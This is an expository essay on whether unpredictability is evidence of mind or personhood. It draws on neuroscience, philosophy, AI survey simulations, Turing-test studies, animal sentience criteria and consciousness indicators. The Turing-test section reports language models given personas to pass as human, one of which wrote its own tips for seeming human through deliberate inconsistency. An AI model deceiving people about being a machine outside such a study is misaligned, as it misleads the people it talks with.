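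These early predictions carried little information. *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* puts their accuracy at 55 to 60 per cent, against 50 per cent for guessing. A forecast that is right 60 per cent of the time has an average error of 0.97 bits, compared with 1 bit for guessing.

An observer may not need the scanner to do this well. People who try to choose at random tend to alternate too often, so their last choice helps predict the next. Lages, Boyle and Jaworska (2013), in *Flipping a coin in your head without monitoring outcomes*, report that a program given only the previous button press predicted the next one 64.1 per cent of the time in a replication of the task. They suggested that the scanner might have been detecting traces of the previous choice. Soon, Allefeld and colleagues (2014), in *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices*, accepted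 that earlier presses predict later ones about as well as Lages and colleagues had found. But when they tried to identify the previous choice from the same early brain activity, they found no information about it, which counts against the suggestion.

Neither side's results say much about deliberation, because the participants had no reason to prefer one button to the other. Someone choosing between two jobs has something to weigh up, but a scanner might predict that choice by detecting the weighing, as in the example of the diner choosing a restaurant. (Most participants in the study of a perfect brain scanner thought that the woman it predicted still acted freely.)

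### How they answer questions

A survey asks about things that people do have reasons for, such as politics and religion. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer as that person would. The current version of the study, which uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, gives these results for 150 questions from a long-running national survey:

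| Method of prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 35% |
| The commonest answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Simulation from age, sex and other demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

An earlier version became known for the figure of 85 per cent. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the simulations matched people's answers 85 per cent as well as the people themselves did when asked again two weeks later, not that 85 per cent of the answers were right.

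The table also shows that some predictions depend very little on the individual. Predicting the most common answer for everyone ignores who they are, and the demographic simulation did only about one percentage point better. Using the interview added another nine points. But neither the interview nor the survey answers helped to predict what people did in games played for real money, where the simulations made more rational choices than the participants.

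Averages are much easier to predict than individuals. Someone who knows that 60 per cent of a town will vote yes in a referendum can be confident of the result, but still has 0.97 bits of uncertainty about each voter. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a simulation that used no interviews or individual training records. The simulation correctly predicted which way groups would differ in their answers 84.3 per cent of the time, where guessing would score about 50 per cent. This figure is higher than any in the table, but it measures predictions about groups, so it does not show that the simulation held more information about Europeans than the interviewer had about the Americans.

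In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues presented Centaur, a language model they trained on more than 10 million choices by some 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts a person's next choice from a description of the task and the choices that person has already made. For people whose data it had not seen in training, its average error was about 0.63 bits per choice, compared with about 0.81 for psychologists' models of the particular tasks and 0.84 for the language model on which Centaur was based.

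Critics have questioned whether this makes Centaur a model of how people think. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that it could recall 256 digits, when people manage about seven, and react in a thousandth of a second. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the description of a task with an instruction to always give the same answer, and Centaur often went on predicting what people had done in the original task. Sabrina Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur through experiments without giving it a real person's earlier choices, and found that its behaviour diverged from people's. Much of Centaur's success may therefore come from regularities in people's sequences of choices, as it did for the program that predicted button presses. Its predictions would still be accurate, but they would be very little evidence of whether the people had deliberated.

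### Character and the honest friend

David Hume thought that we constantly depend on each other's predictability without regarding anyone as less free because of it. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), he described a prisoner who sees that his gaoler's stubbornness blocks his escape as much as the walls do. When the prisoner tries to escape, he works on the stone and iron because they are more likely to give way than the gaoler.

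Hume defined liberty as the power to act or not to act, as one's will determines. The gaoler has this power because he would open the door if he chose to. The prisoner merely knows that he won't choose to. Hume added that we can praise or blame someone for an action only if it came from something lasting in their character.

In his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume noted that people commonly deny that the mad have any liberty, although the actions of the mad are less regular than those of the wise. Anyone who measured freedom by unpredictability would have to rank the mad as freer than the wise. A philosopher who thinks that a free person must be able to act differently in exactly the same circumstances will reject Hume's definition, but still has to explain why a person of reliable character seems no less free than an erratic one.

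Suppose a friend finds a wallet full of cash. She is short of money and briefly considers what she could do with it. Then she thinks about the owner, who may be worse off than she is, and returns the wallet. Her friends would have given odds of 99 to 1 that she would, so their average error in such cases is 0.08 bits. Her behavior fits a simple rule, "If she finds a wallet, she returns it", but she still deliberated. She is a counterexample to the necessity claim, like the commuter who always takes the train.

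As with the commuter, a defender can object that the rule has a limited range, since she wouldn't give the wallet to a stranger who claimed it but couldn't say what was in it. But the necessity claim is much harder to use if it covers only rules that would hold in every circumstance, because her friends have seen her find only a few wallets and can't tell from those whether her rule would always hold.

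### Dennett's conditions of personhood

So far, the question has been whether predictable people deliberate. It is a further question whether they count as persons, in the sense of beings that we can hold responsible or that have full moral claims on us. Dennett (1976), in *Conditions of Personhood*, discussed six conditions that philosophers had proposed, and thought that each was necessary on some interpretation:

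1. A person is rational.
2. We attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to a person.
3. Whether something is a person depends partly on the attitude we take towards it.
4. A person can take the same attitude in return.
5. A person can communicate in language.
6. A person is conscious in some special way, such as being self-conscious.

Dennett's first three conditions for personhood go together, and they require that we can predict a thing's behaviour from the intentional stance. Dennett held that nothing could be a person without meeting this requirement. If he is right, behaviour that defeats every attempt to predict it from goals and beliefs is evidence against personhood, whereas the criterion of predictive difficulty implies the opposite.

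Being predictable from the intentional stance is nowhere near enough to make something a person. Dennett wrote that the stance works, within narrow limits, for a potted ivy that "seeks" the light. The other conditions for personhood concern the kinds of belief and desire we need to attribute.

The fourth requires beliefs or desires about someone else's beliefs or desires. Dennett's example is a dog whose owner is sitting in her favourite chair. She scratches at the front door, and when he gets up to let her out, she runs back and takes the chair. She seems to have wanted him to believe that she wanted to go out. But she may only have learned that he goes to the door when she scratches, in which case she needs no beliefs about what he thinks. Dennett said the evidence would be better if she had done something new, such as growling suspiciously at the window.

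Dennett took his account of the fifth condition from the philosopher Paul Grice. A speaker who tells someone something intends the listener to respond in some way and to recognise that intention, which requires a further layer of beliefs about beliefs. For the sixth condition, Dennett drew on Harry Frankfurt's idea that persons can want to have different desires, as when a smoker wants to stop wanting cigarettes. Dennett thought that to act on that wish, she must ask herself for reasons and try to persuade herself, much as she would another person.

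He connected these abilities with responsibility by drawing on Elizabeth Anscombe's point that we can reason with people about what they did only if they were aware of doing it and can say why. We can't argue someone out of a course of action if they can't take part in such an exchange, so it makes little sense to hold them responsible for it. This argument doesn't depend on how predictable the action was. Unlike an equally predictable vending machine, the honest friend can give her reasons for returning the wallet.

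Dennett declined to call the six conditions sufficient because he thought they describe an ideal that nobody fully meets, and that any threshold short of it would be arbitrary. He noted that judging whether someone is a person is hardest when they have done something terrible, since the facts that seem to make them guilty are also grounds for doubting that they are a person.

### Two objections to Dennett

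Wilson (1984), in *Functionalism and Moral Personhood*, objected that we can predict some human beings without attributing beliefs and desires to them, yet they lose none of their moral standing. He mentioned infants, people in a coma, some people with mental illness, and the inflexible person who is "wed to his routine". He argued that if psychologists could predict everyone from how human minds are built, then on Dennett's view those psychologists would have no moral commitments to anyone. Moral standing would also vary by observer. Wilson imagined a learning computer that could predict its designer mechanically, while the designer could understand the computer only by attributing beliefs to it. The designer would have to grant rights to the computer and accept that it could deny them to him.

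Part of this objection does not apply to Dennett's view, because he required only that the intentional stance work and explicitly allowed that other methods might work too. A man with a fixed routine still has beliefs and desires on this view, because attributing them also predicts his behaviour. But Dennett also advised attributing the simplest beliefs and desires that account for what a thing does. We may never need to attribute beliefs about beliefs to this man, and without those he fails the fourth condition. Wilson is right that this would be a poor reason to deny him moral standing.

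In *On Dennett's Conditions of Personhood*, Young also attacked the fourth condition, using two imaginary cases. Jones is paralysed, deaf, blind and brain-damaged, and has only simple desires, such as to eat and live. He has no idea that other people exist, but we would still grant him rights. Grundy thinks humans are hostile machines and sets out to destroy them. He has no beliefs about anyone's beliefs, yet Young thought we would hold him accountable for his crimes.

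Jones is the more convincing case. Grundy doesn't know that his victims have minds, and many people would regard that as an excuse, even if they wanted to lock him up. The two cases suggest that Dennett's conditions suit one part of personhood, being responsible, better than the other, having a claim to care and protection. Responsibility plausibly requires understanding other people and being able to give reasons, but newborns have a claim to care and protection even though they can do neither.

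Young also argued that Dennett's account is far too broad, since we could say that two bodies in space attract each other because they are in love. Dennett's later reply about the lectern also excludes such cases, because the supposed love adds nothing to our predictions, but his 1976 definition was looser.

### Holding responsible and managing

In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), P. F. Strawson gave a different account of what it means to treat someone as a person. If someone treads on my hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but I will resent him only in the second case. Strawson called resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings *reactive attitudes*. They are responses to the good or ill will that people show us, and they belong to ordinary relationships. He contrasted them with the *objective attitude*, in which we see a person as someone to manage,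 treat, train or avoid. We can talk to someone we see this way, and even negotiate with them, but we can't really reason or quarrel with them.

The objective attitude involves a good deal of prediction. A nurse on a psychiatric ward may watch for signs that a patient is about to become violent, and move the furniture instead of arguing with him. This may be why people find it demeaning to be called predictable, as if the speaker had begun to manage them instead of listening to them.

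However, Strawson thought we take up the objective attitude mainly when a person is temporarily or permanently incapable of ordinary relationships, as with a small child or someone with delusions, and not because the person is easy to predict. A nurse may find a deluded patient much harder to predict than her colleagues, whom she trusts because she knows what they will do. If a colleague broke a promise, she would feel resentment as well as surprise, so she can predict her colleagues confidently and still hold reactive attitudes toward them.

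Strawson added that we can take the objective attitude towards anyone for a while, as a matter of policy, out of curiosity or to relieve the strain of involvement. A pollster who forecasts how a district will vote takes it towards thousands of people at once. This doesn't make the voters any less responsible for their votes, and the pollster can still argue about politics with one of them. Strawson also argued that learning that determinism is true would not lead us to give up the reactive attitudes altogether, because they are too deeply rooted in human life. If so, learning that someone could in principle predict us all wouldn't lead us to give them up either.

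### Predictions that might be persons

In *Nonperson Predicates* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky worried that an AI trying to predict a human being very accurately might build a model of that person so detailed that it was itself a person. The AI might create and delete a great many such models while testing its hypotheses, and each deletion could kill a person.

To prevent this, Yudkowsky wanted a test that an AI could run on a model before using it. The test would return either "certainly not a person" or "don't know", and it must never return "certainly not a person" for a model that is a person. It could return "don't know" for any number of harmless models, although a test that always did so would be useless. The AI would use only models that the test had cleared.

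Easy prediction cannot safely serve as this test. Clearing anything that a simple rule predicts relies on the necessity claim where mistakes matter most, and the honest friend is already a counterexample to that claim. A more extreme counterexample is a detailed simulation of a bookkeeper who adds up columns of figures all day, with the totals as its only output. A pocket calculator could predict every total, so the simulation would be cleared for deletion, even though the simulated bookkeeper might be bored, worry about his children and consider resigning.

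A safer test would be based on the whole mechanism, regardless of how predictable its output is. Counting is enough to show that the thermostat, with 492 possible combinations of states, is too small to contain a person on almost any view. But such a test would rule out very few systems. It would be inconclusive for a chess engine, which few people suspect of being a person, because the engine has far too many states to be ruled out by size alone.

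Easy prediction is still useful because it can make a detailed model unnecessary. Predicting that everyone will give the most common survey answer is right 59.3 per cent of the time, and it requires only a list of 150 answers, so it does not risk creating a person. Yudkowsky's problem arises for an AI that tries to predict people much more accurately. The problem would be hardest to avoid if predicting a person's choices exactly always required reproducing the thoughts behind them, as Krumm and Müller's idea of computational sourcehood suggests. Nobody knows how accurate an AI's predictions could be before its models became a moral concern.

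### Unforeseeable conduct in law

Lawyers and legislators have considered the opposite inference, that conduct nobody could foresee might justify creating a new kind of legal person. Andreas Matthias described the underlying problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). We normally hold the maker or operator of a machine responsible for what it does, but only if that person could know and control how it would behave. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may behave in ways that neither could have predicted. Matthias concluded that we must either stop using such machines or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot deal with some of the harm they do.

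In February 2017, the European Parliament used similar reasoning in a resolution on robots. It noted that robots able to learn would be unpredictable to some degree, and suggested that existing law might therefore fail to cover the damage they caused. It asked the European Commission to consider several remedies, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. One long-term option was to give the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused.

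More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics objected to the proposal in a 2018 open letter, writing that it overestimated what robots could do and rested on a superficial understanding of unpredictability and self-learning. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant had warned in 2017 that people could use electronic persons to escape liability. A company might assign its risks to a robot with no assets, so an injured person who sued the robot would receive no compensation.

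Even if a robot's maker is not to blame for what the robot did because nobody could have foreseen it, it doesn't follow that the robot is to blame. When lightning sets fire to a barn, nobody could have foreseen the strike, but no person is to blame, and neither is the lightning. To show that a robot was responsible in Dennett's sense, one would need evidence that it knew what it was doing and could respond to reasons, and its unpredictability is not evidence of either.

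The law can also fill the gap without finding anyone to blame. Under strict liability, a person who keeps a tiger must pay for the harm it does, even if they were careful and its behaviour was surprising. Young used strict liability for another purpose, to show that we sometimes hold someone liable without asking what they intended. He pointed out that we also give corporations rights and liabilities, although we attribute intentions to them only metaphorically. A legislature could likewise create electronic persons as a convenient way to hold assets and pay claims. That might be good or bad policy, but it would not depend on whether the robots had minds or were hard to predict.

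European law has moved towards making manufacturers pay for harm caused by AI. In a 2020 resolution, the European Parliament stated that AI systems have neither legal personality nor a human conscience. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that go on sale from December 2026, covers software, including AI. Its preamble states that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes. In 2025, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw a separate AI liability proposal that would have made it easier for injured people to prove fault.

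Several American states have gone further and ruled out personhood for AI in advance. Idaho did so in 2022 and Utah in 2024. Utah's law also excludes animals, plants, bodies of water and the weather. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems non-sentient, prevent them from marrying or owning property, and make their developers and users responsible for harm. In Oklahoma, Representative Cody Maynard proposed a ban on AI personhood for the 2026 session. None of these measures depends on how predictable a system is.

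## Comparison with other tests for minds

There are several ways to test for a mind besides predictive difficulty. A judge in a Turing test can try to tell an AI system from a person, a biologist can look for signs of pain, a computer scientist can examine a system's architecture, and a neurologist can measure how a brain responds to a magnetic pulse. These methods test for different mental properties, and any of them can give a wrong result. A legislature can deny personhood to every AI system without testing any of them for a mind.

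### Passing for human

The standard Turing test is Turing's imitation game, with the judge typing to the person and the machine at the same time. The machine passes if judges can't reliably tell which is which. (Turing also forecast how often judges would be right after five minutes by about the year 2000, but as *Who are you?* (2026) notes, his figure of 70 per cent was a prediction and not a pass mark.)

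In earlier tests of this kind, judges spotted older language models more than 90 per cent of the time. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports very different results for newer ones. The study analysed 1,023 games of up to five minutes, played by students and by people recruited online. Some models received only brief instructions to pass as human, while others also received the persona of an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture.

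| Machine | Games in which the judge picked it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with a persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without one | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without one | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without one | 21% |

Longer conversations didn't help the judges much. In a second experiment with 15-minute games, they judged GPT-5 with a persona to be the human 59 per cent of the time, and ELIZA 17 per cent of the time.

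These figures give the likelihood ratio of a judge's verdict. Against ELIZA, judges picked the person as the human in 77 per cent of games and the machine in 23 per cent, so whoever was picked was about 3.3 times as likely to be the person as the machine. Against GPT-4.5 with a persona, the ratio was 27 to 73, or 0.37, so being picked as the human was evidence of being the machine.

A machine can seem more human than people do because judges compare each witness with their own idea of a person, which may be wrong. Jones and Bergen found that judges made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about things like opinions, feelings and humour in half, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They most often explained their verdicts by the witness's style, such as a typo. Judges did best when they said something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its instructions, though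 few tried this and those who did may have been better judges. They were also more often right when they picked a witness as the human because it didn't know something.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected Finnish to be harder for a model because there is less Finnish to learn from and the spoken language differs considerably from the written one. But in 36 games against ChatGPT 5.2, the judges' final verdicts were right in only 17, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. In 23 assessments made before the final verdict, judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person. They were right in 2 of these and wrong in 15, because the model was usually the one writing colloquially.

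Segersven and Henttonen asked the model to write its own instructions for passing as human. The instructions included being occasionally inconsistent, forgetting details and slightly changing its point of view mid-conversation. Nobody tested whether these behaviors helped, but they would make the model harder to predict for reasons unrelated to beliefs or goals, much like the random delays that made the iCub robot's button presses look human.

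Turing proposed his test to replace the question of whether machines can think. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that it increasingly measures humanlikeness, and that the models won by making the kinds of mistakes people make. This seems right, given how few judges tested anyone's reasoning. ELIZA only matches keywords, so the games it won are clear false positives for thinking. Some judges thought it was human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect of an AI. The test also gives false negatives for the people who lost to the machines and for anyone who can think but can't type.

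In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle regard agency as something that observers ascribe in social situations, not as a property of an individual. They would therefore object to the term "false positives", at least for agency. Like the response-dependent view that Proudfoot finds in Turing, their view implies that judges who ascribe agency to ELIZA have made no mistake.

The result also depends on who judges. In *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), language models read pairs of dialogues and tried to pick the one in which both speakers were human. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was right about 78 per cent of the time, so a dialogue can contain traces of a machine that a suitable judge will detect. But for recorded speech, *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports that human judges classified dialogues correctly 73 per cent of the time, while nine AI models averaged 45 per cent.

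### Signs of pain in animals

An octopus would fail the Turing test whatever it felt, so biologists look for other evidence. Schnell, Browning and colleagues, in *Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs*, define sentience as the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant feelings. Their framework, which they developed with the philosopher Jonathan Birch, has eight criteria that concentrate on pain:

1. The animal has nociceptors, which are receptors that respond to harmful stimuli.
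2. Parts of its brain combine information from different senses.
3. Nerves connect the nociceptors to those parts of the brain.
4. Painkillers, anaesthetics or the body's own chemicals change how it responds to harm.
5. It trades off avoiding harm against getting a reward.
6. It tends or guards the injured part of its body.
7. It learns about harm in ways that go beyond simple conditioning, for example by finding new ways to avoid it.
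8. When injured, it values painkillers or anaesthetics, for example by preferring a place where it can get them.

Researchers review the studies of a group of animals and state how confident they are that it meets each criterion. Schnell and colleagues say that no single criterion is conclusive and that each only raises the probability of sentience. The claim that predictive difficulty is evidence of mind has the same form. Schnell and colleagues also merged some criteria from earlier lists to avoid counting similar behaviours as independent evidence. An observer can multiply two likelihood ratios of 3 to get 9 only if the two signs are independent, given whether the animal is sentient. If an animal seeks a painkiller and will also give something up to get one, the two findings are closer to one piece of evidence than to two.

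The fifth criterion involves prediction. A simple reflex should always produce the same response to the same stimulus, so Schnell and colleagues look for responses that also depend on what else the animal wants. For example, according to *Assessing the Welfare of Spiny Lobsters and True Lobsters in Aquaria*, Robert Elwood counts it as a trade-off when shocked hermit crabs abandon low-quality shells.

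Suppose a crab leaves a poor shell after 70 per cent of shocks and a good shell after 30 per cent, and has each kind equally often. An observer who knows only that the crab has had a shock has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether it will leave. Knowing the shell's quality as well reduces this to 0.88 bits. For a second crab that left half the time regardless of its shell, the uncertainty would be 1 bit either way. Both crabs break the rule "if shocked, leave", but only the first crab's behaviour depends on the quality of the shell it would give up. The fifth criterion therefore excludes variation that is only noise, as Bennett's condition does.

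Octopuses meet seven of the eight criteria, cuttlefish and squid four, and nautiluses one. The strongest results for octopuses include an experiment in which the local anaesthetic lidocaine stopped them grooming an injury. The criterion they don't meet appears to be trade-offs, for which Schnell and colleagues found no clear-cut evidence in any cephalopod. In one study, octopuses attacked hermit crabs that carried stinging anemones on their shells, but gave up after repeated stings. This could be a trade-off between pain and food, but to establish that, an experimenter would need to test whether octopuses put up with more stings for better food. In another study, hungry cuttlefish were slower to flee from simulated attacks, but hunger might have made them worse at noticing the attacks rather than more willing to risk them.

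*Sentience in decapod crustaceans* applies the same framework to crabs and their relatives. True crabs meet five criteria with high or very high confidence, while lobsters, crayfish and the group that includes hermit crabs meet three. An earlier version of this research, *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (Birch and colleagues, 2021), contributed to Parliament's decision to include cephalopods and decapods in the UK's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022. *Animal welfare risks from commercial practices involving cephalopod molluscs and decapod crustaceans* notes that scientists still disagree about how to interpret the evidence.

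A low score usually reflects how little research there has been. *Invertebrate sentience and sustainable seafood* reports no clear evidence that any of these animals fails any criterion, and gives shrimps as an example of a barely studied group. If shrimps feel pain, their low score is a false negative.

A delivery robot could be a false positive if it were programmed to multiply the risk of damaging a wheel by the price of a new one, and to compare the result with the fee for the parcel. It would take a rocky path for a large fee but not for a small one. This is a trade-off in a common currency, but few people would think that the robot dreaded the rocks. The robot would fail the criteria about nerves and painkillers, which is a reason to use all eight criteria.

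### When the signs come from human text

Language models present a harder problem because their training text includes a vast number of descriptions of people who are in pain, protect their injuries and give things up to avoid being hurt. A model could therefore describe itself as hurt, ask for relief or sacrifice points in a game to avoid an outcome labelled "painful", only because a person in the text would have done so. Similarly, Jones and Bergen found that questions about human experiences were among the least effective their judges asked, and suggest that this may be because models have so much writing about such experiences to imitate.

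An octopus that grooms a wound hasn't copied the behaviour from accounts of other animals in pain. Suppose 90 per cent of sentient animals would show a particular sign of pain, and 10 per cent of non-sentient animals would show it too. The likelihood ratio is 9. Among systems trained on human text, 90 per cent of sentient ones might also show the sign, but 85 per cent of non-sentient ones could easily show it too, since such a system would produce the sign whether or not it felt anything. The ratio is then 1.06, so the sign is almost useless as evidence of sentience.

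This doesn't show that the model feels nothing. An actor who has toothache can also perform toothache convincingly, so the performance isn't evidence either way. Bodily criteria don't help much here, because a model has no nociceptors but also no tissue for them to protect. To make the behaviour informative again, researchers would have to reduce the 85 per cent figure. They might train a model on text that never mentions feelings and see whether it still behaves as if some outcomes hurt, or trace what inside an existing model produces the behaviour.

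### Indicators in the architecture

In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and many co-authors used scientific theories of consciousness to derive 14 properties that a computer system might have if it were conscious. Their proposed method mostly avoids judging behaviour.

According to global workspace theory, for example, the brain contains many specialised processes that work in parallel. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all of them, and the workspace has room for only some information at a time. An assessor would therefore check whether an AI system has specialised parts, a bottleneck between them, and a way to send whatever passes through the bottleneck to all the parts. The assessor would also look for the indicators that the other theories suggest. A system with more indicators is a better candidate for consciousness, but no fixed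 number makes it conscious.

Two competent assessors who know every detail of a system's design could still disagree about whether it has an indicator. In a transformer, for example, each layer reads from a shared stream of numbers and adds to it. One assessor might call that stream a workspace, while the other might object that it lacks the necessary bottleneck, because the stream is wide and information doesn't obviously have to compete to enter it.

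The result also depends on how probable the assessor finds the underlying theories. As *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) points out, the 2023 report took as a working hypothesis *computational functionalism*, the view that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness, whatever the system is made of. An assessor might give this hypothesis a probability of 50 per cent and, if it is true, give global workspace theory 30 per cent. On this account, that assessor should give a system with every workspace indicator and no others a probability of about 15 per cent of being conscious. Someone who thought that consciousness required living cells would give it close to zero. According to Chandaria and colleagues, the 2025 revision presents the method more formally and argues that assessors can also use it with theories that reject computational functionalism.

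A programmer could probably satisfy the workspace indicators with a few hundred lines of code, using three small modules and a slot that holds one message at a time. Hardly anyone would believe that this program was conscious, so it is a plausible false positive. The higher-order indicators could produce false negatives, because higher-order theories require a system to represent its own mental states in some way. A newborn might feel pain without being able to do this, and an assessor who relied on these indicators would miss the newborn's pain.

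The 2023 report concluded that no AI system was then conscious, but that there were no obvious technical barriers to building a system that satisfied the indicators. The same researchers have not published scores for the models of 2026. The closest substitute is the Digital Consciousness Model, which produced a likelihood ratio below 1 for language models. The illustrative probabilities of Chandaria and colleagues vary so widely between theories that most of the disagreement about current models is evidently about the theories rather than the models.

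### The response to a magnetic pulse

A person with severe brain damage may be conscious but unable to move or speak. Doctors normally look for signs such as following an object with the eyes, and a patient who can't produce any may seem to have no awareness at all. Adenauer Casali and colleagues introduced the *perturbational complexity index* in 2013 to test such patients. As *Managing disorders of consciousness* notes, measuring the brain's response to a magnetic pulse requires neither movement nor cooperation from the patient. *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness* describes how to calculate the index:

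1. *Pulse.* A coil held against the head produces a brief magnetic pulse, which activates the part of the cortex beneath it.
2. *Recording.* Electrodes on the scalp record the brain's electrical activity for the next 300 milliseconds.
3. *Grid.* Software estimates which parts of the cortex the activity came from. A statistical test then fills in a grid of places and moments, with 1 where the pulse changed the activity and 0 everywhere else.
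4. *Compression.* An algorithm measures how far the grid can be compressed, and the result is adjusted to a standard scale.

The compression uses the Lempel-Ziv method, which reads a string of digits from left to right and ends a chunk as soon as the chunk contains something new. The more chunks there are, the less the string can be compressed:

| Sixteen digits | Chunks | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 0000000000000000 | 0, then repetition to the end | 2 |
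| 0101010101010101 | 0, 1, then repetition to the end | 3 |
| 0110100011101001 | 0, 1, 10, 100, 0111, 01001 | 6 |

According to *Assessing Consciousness through Neurofeedback and Neuromodulation*, the pulse sets off activity that spreads to other regions in people who are awake but stays near the coil in people in non-REM sleep. A sleeping person's grid is therefore mostly zeros and compresses well. If the pulse set off the same wave everywhere, the grid would contain many ones but would still compress well, because every row would be the same. A high score requires activity that spreads widely and differs from place to place.

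Like predictive difficulty, the index increases as the pattern becomes harder to compress. Random activity is also hard to compress, and counting it would make the index useless, so researchers repeat the pulse many times and keep only the activity that reliably follows it. Random activity differs from one pulse to the next, so it mostly averages out and leaves zeros in the grid. Someone who had seen the average response to a hundred pulses could predict the response to the next one fairly well, even in a person with a very high score.

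Casali and colleagues found scores of 0.19 to 0.31 in patients who were awake but showed no awareness, and 0.32 to 0.49 in *minimally conscious* patients, who show small but definite signs of it. Later researchers have used a cutoff validated on a separate group of people. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* reports how it performed on new patients:

| Diagnosis from behaviour | Patients | Above the cutoff |
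|---|---|---|
| Minimally conscious | 12 | 11 |
| Unresponsive | 11 | 4 |

A larger study, described in *Revolutionizing treatment for disorders of consciousness*, included 38 minimally conscious patients and detected 94 per cent of them.

The minimally conscious patient who scored below the cutoff is a false negative if the diagnosis was right. The four unresponsive patients who scored above it are harder to classify. If all 11 unresponsive patients were unconscious, a high score was 92 per cent likely in a conscious patient and 36 per cent likely in an unconscious one, which gives a likelihood ratio of only 2.5. If those four were conscious and the other seven weren't, the test produced no false positives. The patients' behaviour can't show which is closer to the truth, and doctors need the test most for unresponsive patients like these.

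Applying the calculation to something other than a brain gives a clearer false positive. Rule 30, the cellular automaton whose centre cells look random, responds to a small disturbance the same way every time. Turning one cell black in a row of white ones changes more and more cells, in an irregular pattern that Lempel-Ziv would compress poorly. Rule 30 would presumably score high, though nobody thinks its cells are conscious. Casali and colleagues designed the index for brains, where there are independent reasons to connect this kind of response with consciousness, and its success there gives little reason to trust it on a computer.

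### The tests side by side

The table shows how six cases fare on predictive difficulty and the four other tests. Predictive difficulty here means difficulty for an ordinary observer who can't run a copy of the system. Some entries are estimates, since nobody has carried out all of these tests.

| | Predictive difficulty | Turing test | Signs of pain | AI indicators | Response to a pulse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
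| Die | High | Fails | None | None | No repeatable pattern |
| Digger wasp | Low while she repeats her routine | Can't take part | Too little research | Not designed for animals | Not developed for insects |
| Octopus | Probably high | Can't take part | Meets 7 of 8 criteria | Not designed for animals | Not developed for octopuses |
| Unresponsive but conscious patient | Very low | Can't take part | None in behaviour | Not designed for patients | Probably high |
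| Chess engine | High | Fails | None | Few, if any | Doesn't apply |
| Current language model | High | Can pass with the right instructions | Can imitate them in text | Some, on disputed readings | Doesn't apply |

A die scores high only on predictive difficulty. The other tests exclude it because they require more than variation, such as a sensible answer, a response to injury or a consistent effect from repeated identical pulses.

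The unresponsive patient is the reverse case. The prediction that she will not respond is always right at the bedside, so the necessity claim implies that she has no mind, although we have supposed that she is conscious. Her doctors would make the same mistake if they relied on conversation or signs of pain. Only the magnetic pulse is likely to detect her consciousness, because it tests her brain directly and doesn't depend on what she can do. She is a worse problem for the criterion than the honest friend who returns the wallet, because people can at least ask that friend for her reasons.

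The digger wasp is a case where it matters whether a test can distinguish a negative result from a missing one. Her repeated visits to the nest make her easy to predict, and an observer who uses the evidence claim has to count that against her having a mind. Someone looking for signs of pain would say only that too few people have looked. Her routine is also poor evidence for or against pain, because nothing in Fabre's experiment hurt her.

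Predictive difficulty and signs of pain probably both favor attributing a mind to the octopus, but they don't support that conclusion equally well. An octopus might be hard to predict merely because of noise. When it stops grooming a wound after an injection of lidocaine, however, it becomes easier to predict, and this change supports the idea that the wound had hurt.

The chess engine deliberates in the sense used here, but none of the four alternatives would detect this, because they test for humanlikeness, pain or consciousness. A version of the devaluation test for rats would work better. For example, an experimenter could reward the engine for losing its queen and see whether it started to give the queen away. Predictive difficulty would not distinguish the engine from a pseudo-random generator, because it would be equally high for both.

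The tests' results differ most for the language model. It can pass the Turing test and produce signs of pain in text, but we would expect a good imitator of human writing to do both, whether or not it has experiences. The indicators are better evidence because a model can't acquire a workspace by describing one, although their weight depends on disputed theories. Predictive difficulty is the weakest evidence because it depends on the model's temperature setting and on whether the observer can run a copy.
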